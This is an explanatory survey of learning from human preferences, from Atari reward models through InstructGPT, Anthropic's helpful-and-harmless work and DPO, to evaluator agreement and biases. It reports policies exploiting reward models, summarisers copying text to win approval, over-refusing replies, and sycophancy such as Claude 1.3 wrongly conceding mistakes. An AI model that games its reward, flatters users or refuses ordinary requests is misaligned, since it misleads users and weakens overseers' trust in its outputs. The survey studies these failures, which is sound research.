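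In the same year, Leike and colleagues proposed reward modelling as a general way to make AI systems act as their users intend. In their approach, a reward model learns what to achieve and a separate policy learns how to achieve it. The user only needs to recognise a good result, not know which action led to it. A policy trained this way can also surpass its teacher, which is hard to do by imitation. The proposal rests on two assumptions, and Leike and colleagues say that success is not guaranteed.

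The first assumption is that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Leike and colleagues argue that most people can work out what others want, and that neural networks have learned other concepts nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. They see no reason why a model couldn't learn intentions too, given enough examples.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of blocks. When Ibarz and colleagues used human evaluators for this game, the evaluators gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. The learned reward therefore sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The reward model may have learned the evaluators' judgements quite well, but they were rewarding a useful step rather than the goal. Similarly, in Montezuma's Revenge, evaluators marked down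 clips in which the player died, and the resulting policy was passive. Rewarding useful steps had helped with Ant and Enduro, so it is hard to know in advance when it will do harm.

It is also unclear how accurate a reward model needs to be. Leike and colleagues reproduce plots of learned reward against true score for all nine games, and count Hero among those where the two agree well. Yet Hero is also one of the three games in which a new policy exploited the frozen model. The plots cover the behaviour of one successful policy, and a reward model can be right about nearly everything that policy does but badly wrong about something it never tries. Leike and colleagues call this kind of exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

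### Is judging easier than doing?

The second assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. A standard example from computer science is finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once, using only existing roads. With 30 towns, there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible orders, and no known method is fast in every case, but anybody can check a proposed route by following its 30 roads. Most computer scientists believe that this gap between finding and checking is real for a large class of problems, and Leike and colleagues take that as support for the assumption. However, unlike a route, which is either valid or not, an essay takes much the same kind of judgement to check as to write.

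"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" rests on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour, with an exception for yes-or-no questions. For example, someone told that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime can't evaluate that answer without solving the problem. According to the paper, the assumption holds again once the user asks for an explanation. This works very well for 2⁶⁷ − 1, because the explanation is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, which takes a few minutes to multiply out. A medical or legal question rarely has an explanation that settles the matter like this, and a persuasive explanation may still be wrong.

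Whether a task is easier to judge than to do also seems to depend on what the evaluator sees, as well as on the task itself. The contractors had all played Qbert, which is easy to play at a basic level, but they apparently found it hard to judge clips of under two seconds.

### Help with judging

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for outcomes that are too long, technical or slow to unfold for any unaided person to judge. A developer first trains an assistant on a task that people can evaluate. The assistant then helps people evaluate a more capable system on a harder task, and that system can help them evaluate the next one.

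The main example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading whole novels for every comparison would take far too long, so developers would first train assistants to summarise the plot, trace how the characters develop and check the grammar. Most educated people could judge the assistants' work, because each task covers one aspect of the book and produces much less text. An evaluator would then use this work to compare two novels, and the comparisons would be used to train the writing system.

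In ordinary reward modelling, the policy is trained to produce an output that a person can see is good. The proposal adds an assistant, so the requirement can be stronger, for instance that the output is a plan that withstands every objection. No person could examine all the objections, but if the assistant finds the strongest one, the person only has to judge whether it succeeds. Each further assistant adds another layer of this kind, which lets people set tasks whose success they couldn't check directly.

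This works only if the separate evaluations cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the novel's ending follows from its plot, the novelist could get high rewards for endings that make no sense. Leike and colleagues suggest training one system to divide up the evaluation and another to find anything the first leaves out.

The larger uncertainty is whether mistakes accumulate. If each system lost 5 percent of the accuracy of the one that helped to judge it, only 77 percent of the original accuracy would remain after five steps. The loss could be much smaller if later systems caught earlier mistakes. Leike and colleagues leave this question open and report no experiment on it. At this stage, recursive reward modelling was an argument about how supervision might scale, and the Atari results were evidence only for its first step.

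### Judging the outcome or the decision

All these experiments assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead respond to how good the decisions in a clip were. For example, one clip might show a car speeding towards a brick wall but end before it hits, while in another the driver avoids a crash but scrapes the car. The second clip has the lower total because only it contains damage, but most people would surely prefer it.

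Knox and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by regret, the reward lost by not acting as well as possible. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

*V*(start) − [total reward in the clip + *V*(end)],

where *V* is the reward that the best possible play would earn from that point on. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. Two clips both begin five steps away and last two steps, one going towards the destination and the other away from it. Each has a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of total reward, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 98 percent chance of being preferred.

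To test this on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers to drive a van around a grid, with rewards and penalties expressed in dollars, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences better than total reward did, with an average comparison loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would give 0.69. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 54 percent for the usual total-reward model. The improvement was real but modest, and both models left most of the variation unexplained. More direct evidence comes from pairs with the same gap in total reward, where people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects had improved more.

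The choice of model mattered most when there was little data. With subsets of roughly 18 to 91 preferences, reward learning based on regret produced a near-optimal driver more often than the other method. Both methods always produced one with about 180 preferences or more.

Knox and colleagues also prove that preferences based on total reward can leave the goal undetermined, even with unlimited data. Adding 2 points to every step of the van's journey makes each step worth 1 point instead of −1. The totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so preferences based on totals don't change. But the best policy changes, because the van now scores more by never arriving. Preferences based on regret would reverse, which would distinguish the two rewards. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem when they removed early endings, because adding a constant can't change the best policy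 if every run has the same length.

The 2017 contractors may also have judged differently from Knox's drivers, because their instructions told them to consider only what happened in the clip, which discourages thinking about where the car is heading. Knox and colleagues expect training and interface design to affect how people judge, so their result doesn't show which model fits every set of comparisons. The Enduro contractors, at least, seem to have credited good driving before it earned any points.

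Regret is harder to use, because computing it requires knowing the best possible play under a reward that is still being learned. Knox and colleagues approximated it for a small grid with six reward features and did not test it with deep networks. The regret account also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful in a game they barely know. But the two accounts agree when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events, because the *V* terms then cancel. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if the conversation ends there.

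## Rewarding whole texts by human preference, 2019–2023

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which is called pretraining. The pretrained model is already a policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next token, but it has learned to continue text as its sources would, whether or not that is useful to the reader. From 2019, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons to change this, adapting the method from the Atari experiments to pretrained language models.

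### One number for a whole text

To make a text reward model, developers copy a pretrained language model and replace its last layer. The old layer turns the long list of numbers that represents the text inside the network into a probability for each next token. The new layer starts with random weights and turns the same list into a single number. The network processes the prompt and the complete answer, and its output at the end is the reward for the whole text. Training fits these rewards to the evaluators' choices with the comparison loss.

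Pretraining gives the reward model some grasp of meaning before it is trained on human judgements. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested their reward models on human-written summaries and copies with the participants' roles swapped. The larger model scored the original higher 97.2 percent of the time. A word-overlap metric would give the two versions nearly the same score.

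The policy receives its reward only after the last token, so a 48-token summary resembles a game with 48 moves and one result. The usual training algorithm in these years was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes texts more likely if they score better than expected. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

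### The KL penalty

A reward model is trained only on the kinds of text that people compared, so its scores for other text may be wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed that a policy can exploit such errors. They trained a policy to write positive-sounding fiction, using an automatic classifier of product reviews as the reward. With no limit on how far it could move from the original model, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". PPO does not prevent this because it restricts only the size of each update, and many small updates can still add up to a large change.

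Researchers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the model it started from. The full reward that Stiennon and colleagues used is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Here *x* is the post, *y* is the summary and *r* is the reward model's score. The policy in training gives the summary a probability π(y|x), while the starting model gave it π₀(y|x). Developers choose the positive number β. If a summary is ten times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. A summary that has become less likely gets a small bonus.

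The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so on average the extra term is a penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from always producing the same few texts, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also intended the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their evaluators judged only the style of a continuation.

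### The best policy under the penalty

The penalty makes it possible to write down the best policy exactly. For one prompt, training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sums run over all possible texts. Now define a candidate policy by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, *Z*, so that the results add up to 1:

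π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for *r* in the first formula cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive. *J* is therefore largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. The best policy assigns each text a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β).

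Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × exp(2), or 0.739, and the first's stays at 0.9. Dividing by their total, 1.639, gives the second answer a probability of about 45 percent. With β at 0.1, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × exp(10), or about 2,203, and its probability exceeds 99.9 percent.

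At the higher β, always giving the better answer would score worse than leaving the model unchanged. It would earn the full reward of 1, but the KL divergence would be log 10, or 2.30, and the penalty would be half of that, 1.15, so *J* would be −0.15. The starting model scores 0.10, and the best policy scores 0.25.

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. It also depends on the starting model. At a β of 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000, but an answer that began with one chance in a billion remains very unlikely. In practice, training may also stop short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best policy for a small model and found that the trained policy was still significantly short of it after two million sampled texts, though much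 longer training largely closed the gap.

### Cheerful fiction and copied summaries

For their main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters. Evaluators read an excerpt from a novel and picked the best of four continuations, so they could compare several outputs after reading the excerpt once. In one set of judgements they favoured happy continuations, and in another they favoured vivid physical description.

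About 5,000 judgements were enough for each style. Evaluators preferred the trained policy's continuations to those of the original GPT-2 for 88 percent of excerpts with the first style and 86 percent with the second. Collecting four times as many judgements made no clear difference. For happy continuations, a policy trained on the human judgements also beat one trained on the review classifier 77 percent of the time, so the judgements contained information about happy fiction that the classifier's scores did not.

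Summarising was harder. Policies trained on 60,000 judgements for each of two datasets learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent of the time for news articles. Evaluators still preferred these summaries to the human-written references for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles. However, a program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained policy by 55 to 45 on posts and 60 to 40 on news.

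Copying helps accuracy, since a sentence taken from an article is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, they found 26 of the policy's post summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate the reference summaries. The researchers instructed evaluators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. This can explain why the policy learned to copy, but not why evaluators so strongly preferred copied sentences to human summaries. The researchers suspected that some evaluators were looking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the evaluators had judged a different quality from the one the researchers wanted the policy to learn.

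While revising their code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured whatever evaluators disliked. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the combination kept the policy's output close to natural language. Evaluators had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any evaluator stop a run, just as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to halt an assembly line.

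### Summaries that beat the references

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected judgements so that evaluators would judge quality as the researchers did. They trained evaluators more closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often evaluators agreed with researchers. They also collected judgements in large batches between the model's training runs, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had collected them during training, which made poor work hard to catch in time.

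The new dataset contained 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. The policies came from the same family as GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, and first learned to imitate summaries that the posts' authors had written. Evaluators preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human references 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the rate was 43 percent. Comparisons gave the smaller policy a way to improve on its examples, which imitation did not. Its longer summaries account for part of the gain.

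Summaries copied from Reddit posts did badly in Stiennon and colleagues' study, although evaluators in the earlier study had preferred a post's first three sentences to the reference summary 97 percent of the time. Both studies took posts from the same source, though Stiennon and colleagues filtered them more strictly. Most of the reversal probably came from differences in who judged the summaries and what the researchers had taught them to look for.

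The policies also summarised news articles well, although their summarisation training had included none. One with 6.7 billion parameters nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Choosing summaries by their ROUGE score soon stopped improving quality, and at a much lower level than choosing them by the reward model's score. In one test, however, optimising a policy heavily against the reward model made its summaries worse.

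These gains took about 320 days of computing on a single graphics processor to train the larger policy, and thousands of hours of evaluators' time to collect the comparisons. The researchers lacked the resources to put the same effort into collecting high-quality written examples. Their result shows that training on comparisons can beat imitating summaries by ordinary Reddit users, but not whether the policy would have learned as much from summaries written by the same evaluators.

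### InstructGPT

In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to nearly any request a customer might make. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. About 57 percent of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18 percent were for classifying text or answering questions, tasks that could be scored automatically using public datasets.

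InstructGPT was trained in three stages, which became the standard recipe. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them using roughly 13,000 prompts. Then contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings. Finally, PPO trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human judgements, using the reward model's scores and a KL penalty.

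Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons from all prompts together, the reward model trained on each answer repeatedly and overfitted after one pass through the data. They solved this by grouping all the comparisons for a prompt into one training step, which was also faster because the network had to process each answer only once.

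Training for the contractors' approval made the policy worse at some older tests, such as answering questions about a passage and translating French. A larger KL penalty did not fully fix this and lowered the reward considerably. Adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text worked better, although some of the decline remained.

Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The supervised and reinforcement learning stages for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 percent as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining, so at least for these customers, training on human feedback improved answers with much less computing than building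 a larger model.

InstructGPT also learned to go along with its users. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers attributed such answers to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. The model also hedged on questions with fairly clear answers, which the researchers thought might come from their instruction to reward humility. When a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote more of it than GPT-3 did, because the training had put helpfulness first.

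### A helpful and harmless assistant

A month later, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a similar project that treated harmlessness as a separate aim. Evaluators held conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one version of the task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, which produced about 118,000 comparisons. In the other, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which produced about 44,000. The researchers mostly let evaluators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

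Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, since a refusal is often harmless but unhelpful. A reward model trained mainly on comparisons for one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both sets of comparisons largely solved this for the reward model, especially at larger sizes, but the policies were harder to balance. Some early policies advised users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

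Bai and colleagues traced the problem to how they had collected the data. A model can easily give the less harmful of two replies by saying "I can't answer that", but being helpful takes much more skill. Because evaluators had always continued the conversation with the worse reply, the data also contained few examples of a good response to someone determined to do harm. Such a response might explain the refusal or try to talk the person out of the plan. They partly corrected the balance by training on more requests for help, and recommended that others ask evaluators to choose the better reply.

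Their other main addition was to repeat the process roughly every week. Evaluators talked to each new policy, and their choices were used to train a new reward model and then another policy. In a controlled test of two policies trained on equal numbers of comparisons, evaluators clearly preferred the one whose comparisons included replies from later, better models. This agrees with the Atari experiments, where a reward model worked best while people were still judging the policy's latest behaviour.

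The KL penalty was very small, with β set to 0.001. The divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1 points, about the difference between a 50 and a 52.5 percent chance of being preferred. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary. The limited amount of training presumably kept the policy near its starting point.

They also found that, for much of training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times the divergence. They conjecture that a small change in the policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the divergence in proportion to the square of that size. If so, most of the training made only small adjustments to what the model could already do.

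### Training without a separate reward model

By 2023, a developer using the full method had to run a policy, its starting model, a reward model and usually a value function, and to generate new text throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed most of this by using the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a reward determines the best policy, a policy also reveals the reward for which it would be best:

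r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

*Z* is the obstacle, because it is a sum over every possible text. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more than 10²²⁵ texts of 48 tokens. But *Z* is the same for every answer to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so it cancels. This is the constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot determine, and here it doesn't need to be known. What remains is a score that takes two probabilities to compute,

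s(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)].

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces the reward model's score with this one in the ordinary comparison loss, and adjusts the policy to reduce that loss. In the two-answer example, suppose β is 0.5 and the policy has moved from probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.549 and 0.451. The first answer's score is 0.5 × log(0.549/0.9), or −0.25, and the second's is 0.5 × log(0.451/0.1), or 0.75. The gap is 1, which is the difference in reward that produced the new probabilities.

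Training needs only the comparisons and the starting model. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the current scores rank the pair wrongly. A simpler version without this weighting could make the text degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train.

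Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to about 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, chose DPO's summaries over the human references about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for PPO's. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. For dialogue, the researchers could not find a prompt or sampling setting that made a publicly available PPO model beat a plain pretrained model, Pythia-2.8B, so they used the best of 128 samples as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO did about as well or better. These results show that the simpler method was competitive, but not that it would beat a well-tuned PPO system at the scale of InstructGPT.

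DPO's main disadvantage is that it learns only from pairs of answers that somebody has already judged, which may come from a different model, whereas PPO generates new answers during training and learns from their scores. DPO therefore cannot use prompts without judged answers, such as the 31,000 in the last stage of InstructGPT's training. A developer can collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and train again, as Anthropic did each week, but this brings back some of the work that DPO avoids.

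The loss also depends only on the gap between two scores, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to texts that nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues left open how over-optimisation appears in DPO. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the absence of a reward model as an advantage, because a poor one can badly damage the policy. But the comparisons still contain the evaluators' mistakes, and without a separate reward model, developers have one less place to look for them.

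### The same judgement as teacher and examiner

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers moved to tasks that had no independent measure of success. In the Atari experiments, people's judgements trained the policy, but the hidden game score showed whether it had learned to play. A summary has no hidden score, so researchers asked people which summary was better, often the same people whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues called this "perilous", because a high win rate shows that the policy has learned to please its evaluators, which can mean catering to their bad habits. Their own summarisers had high win rates, and they found the copying only by reading the summaries.

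Later projects added checks. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of evaluators who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first did. The policy is therefore unlikely to have merely learned the first group's quirks, but both groups could still make the same mistake, so the researchers also used tests with known answers. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Rafailov and colleagues instead used GPT-4 for most of the grading, after checking that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

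The scores from this period are now of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Developers have also replaced much of the human judgement. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used feedback from a model to train for harmlessness. From 2024, developers used automatic checkers for much of the training on mathematics and code, and model judges with written criteria for a growing share of open-ended tasks. Textbooks from 2025 still cover comparison-based reward models, DPO, the KL penalty and the formula for the best policy under that penalty.

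## How reliable human judgements are

Stiennon and colleagues showed seven evaluators a Reddit post by someone anxious about shopping for a wedding dress, along with two summaries. One summary covered the main worries but claimed that the writer had doubts about trying on dresses, which the post didn't quite say. The other was accurate but mentioned only a fear of crying and offending a future mother-in-law. Four evaluators preferred the broader summary and three preferred the accurate one. They could disagree without misreading the post, because the instructions asked for both coverage and accuracy but gave no fixed rule for weighing them. The researchers picked this pair as an example of a hard comparison, but evaluators disagree about easier ones too, and a reward model learns from all their answers.

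### How often people agree

An agreement rate means little without the rate that guessing would produce. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, evaluators chose the best of four texts, so two people guessing would agree 25 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another on about 60 percent of choices, and with their contractors on 38 percent for happy fiction and 46 percent for summaries of Reddit posts. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, evaluators chose between two summaries, so guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. The contractors agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent.

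A common correction for chance, called kappa, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Agreement can be corrected for chance, giving a score of 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 25 percent in the first project and 50 percent in the second, the researchers agreed with one another about equally well in both, at 0.47 and 0.46. The contractors' agreement with the researchers rose from 0.17 for fiction and 0.28 for summaries in the first project to 0.54 in the second. By then, contractors agreed with researchers at least about as well as researchers agreed with one another, but the researchers still disagreed among themselves about as much as before. The raw agreement rates in the second project were 77 percent between contractors and researchers and 73 percent among researchers, with standard errors of 2 and 4 points, so the difference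 may be due to chance.

Later projects had similar rates of agreement. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and a second group that Ouyang and colleagues hired as a check did so about 77 percent of the time. In Bai and colleagues' project at Anthropic, where evaluators mostly applied their own standards, researchers and evaluators agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

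Experts do not agree much more often than non-experts. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time on average, a kappa of about 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts.

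The researchers treat 71.4 percent, the rate at which two experts agree, as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these judgements. Their own model reaches 65.7 percent, but it may have more room to improve than they suggest, because the real limit probably lies between 71 and 83 percent. The lower figure is correct only if every pair of reports is either obvious to all experts or splits them evenly. If instead all pairs are equally hard, and each expert has a probability *q* of picking the report that most experts would pick, two experts agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This equals 71.4 percent when *q* is 83 percent, so a model that always made the majority's choice would match a single expert 83 percent of the time.

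Evaluators can also agree often even when their judgements contain little information. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), most evaluators gave a "satisfied" verdict on about 80 percent of items. Two people who each gave that verdict at random 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of items (0.8² + 0.2²). The evaluators of Indonesian conversations agreed 70 percent of the time, and their kappa was only 0.09. The researchers argue that this doesn't mean the evaluators were guessing, and kappa does tend to be low when most items deserve the same verdict. But a reward model needs to learn which items deserve a different verdict, and these judgements contain little reliable information about that.

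People also agree less often when the answers they compare are similar in quality. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 80 percent of the time when comparing a summary from an imitation-trained model with the human reference, but about 65 percent of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern among experts, who agreed substantially more about three systems of clearly different quality than about six that included several similar ones. Reward modelling therefore gets harder as the policy improves, because a good policy mostly produces answers of similar quality, and evaluators must compare those answers to improve it further.

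The researchers in the summary project agreed on about 95 percent of the comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can expose a missed sentence or a misunderstood instruction, but it can also lead one person to defer to another, so this agreement doesn't prove that their final choices were better. Some disagreements come from different values, and no amount of discussion would resolve them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something researchers should study, not only as an error to remove from the data.

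### Random error and bias

Suppose that careful evaluators would prefer answer A to answer B 90 percent of the time, but haste reverses 20 percent of their choices at random. A then wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74,

or 74 percent of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A remains ahead, as it would at any reversal rate below 50 percent. More judgements make this order easier to see. A single judgement favours B 26 percent of the time, while the majority of three does so 17 percent of the time and the majority of 25 about 0.5 percent.

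Random error still shrinks the gaps in reward between answers, and it shrinks large gaps more than small ones. With a fifth of choices reversed, even an answer that everyone prefers is chosen only 80 percent of the time, so no gap can exceed 1.39. If evaluators make more random errors on technical questions than on simple ones, the reward model will also underestimate how much quality matters on the technical questions.

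A reward model can average out random errors across different texts, even if each pair of texts is judged only once. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on judgements from people who often contradicted one another. On one set of summaries, their larger model agreed with individual contractors 71 percent of the time, slightly more often than the contractors agreed with one another (69 percent).

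Unlike random error, a bias that evaluators share does not average out with more judgements. Suppose a short answer deserves a score 0.5 higher than a long one, so unbiased evaluators would prefer it 62 percent of the time. If a liking for length adds 0.8 to the long answer's score, they will prefer the short one only 43 percent of the time, which reverses the order. With 100 judgements, the standard error on that 43 percent is about 5 points, so the result might look uncertain. With 10,000, it is about half a point, and the researchers would be confident of the wrong order.

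Agreement rates do not reveal a bias that all evaluators share. If all evaluators like long answers, they may even agree more often than unbiased evaluators would, because length is easy to see. To find the bias, researchers need information beyond the evaluators' choices, such as the length of each answer or a check of its facts.

### Length

Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries than the human references. To estimate how much the extra length helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted which summary people would choose, based on which policies wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, lowered the policies' success rate against the references by about 5 percentage points, but the regression still predicted that people would prefer the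 larger policy's summaries about 65 percent of the time. At that model size, length explained about a third of the advantage that training on comparisons had over imitation.

The third of the advantage associated with length may reflect sound judgement, because a longer summary can include more of the post, and the instructions asked evaluators to consider whether a summary represented the post well. The regression cannot separate useful extra content from padding.

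Another test gives better evidence of bias in the reward model. The researchers asked contractors to improve existing summaries, then asked other contractors to choose between the original and the edited version without knowing which was which. The results depended on whether the edit had made the summary longer or shorter:

| Edit | People preferred the edit | Larger reward model preferred the edit |
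|---|---|---|
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |

People may be right to favour edits that shorten the text less often than edits that lengthen it, since adding a missing fact could be a bigger improvement than removing a spare phrase. But the reward model matched people on edits that lengthened the text and fell 10 points below them on edits that shortened it. It had apparently learned to favour length more strongly than its evaluators did. A fairly harmless tendency in people's judgements can therefore become more serious in the reward.

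### Confident style

Evaluators may also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people judged answers generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity, and marked the errors in them. They preferred the more assertive answers. Assertiveness also influenced the errors they marked, so these were not an independent check on their preferences. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

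The study also contains preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes a model disproportionately more assertive. The researchers suggest using trained and paid evaluators, or having several evaluators judge each answer and combining their judgements carefully. Training could help people resist a confident tone, and paying them for careful work could give them time to check claims. But if the evaluators all trust confident answers, a simple majority vote would only make the bias more consistent.

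### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants. When a user challenged its answers, one of the assistants, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. The researchers then investigated whether human comparisons could be a cause of sycophancy.

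*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a logistic regression used these labels to predict which answer people had chosen. The regression predicted the choice correctly for 71.3 percent of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and people also favoured truthful answers. Because GPT-4 supplied the labels, any bias in how it compared the answers would affect the result.

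In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Five crowdworkers chose between an answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers did not hold the beliefs themselves, so they were less susceptible to flattery than a real user would be, but they could not check facts online. The researchers also selected the most persuasive of 4,096 sycophantic answers for each misconception, so the experiment tests whether people can resist very convincing errors, not how often they encounter them. Policies can also learn to mislead evaluators during training.

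The reward model used to train Claude 2 also scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, though this may partly reflect a reasonable preference for more explanation. When the correction included an explanation, the sycophantic answer still scored higher for 45 percent of the hardest misconceptions. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present at the start, so human comparisons were probably only one cause.

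In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often right. They used a model judge to rate how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The judge's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's on more than 90 percent of test items, although model judges have biases of their own. The researchers applied the judge to Bai and colleagues' comparisons, to votes on the public website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset built with evaluators in five countries.

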